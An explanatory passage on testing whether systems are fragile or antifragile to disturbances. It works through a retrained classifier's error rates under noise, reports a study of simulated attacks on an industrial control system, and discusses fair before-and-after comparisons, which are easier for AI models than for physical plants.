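The second requirement can hold without the first. Suppose engineers retrain classifier A after a noisy period, and its error rates at the three noise levels fall from 9%, 10% and 19% to 8%, 9% and 15%. A now makes fewer errors at every level, but H is still positive, at +2.5 points, so A remains fragile to noise.

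Flowerday and colleagues also examined data from simulated attacks on an industrial control system. The average disturbance shrank over successive attacks (rank correlation −0.69). The system may have coped better, or the later attacks may have been milder. The researchers do not claim to have shown antifragility, because that would require repeating a comparable attack after a known adaptation.

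They add that engineers should not tailor the adaptation to the exact disturbance used in the retest. Otherwise, the system may have learned to handle that disturbance without becoming better at handling similar ones. Comparing the old and new configurations fairly is often difficult in a power station or factory, where engineers may have only one physical system. It is easier for many AI models, because a developer can keep a copy of the old version and test both versions on the same new cases.
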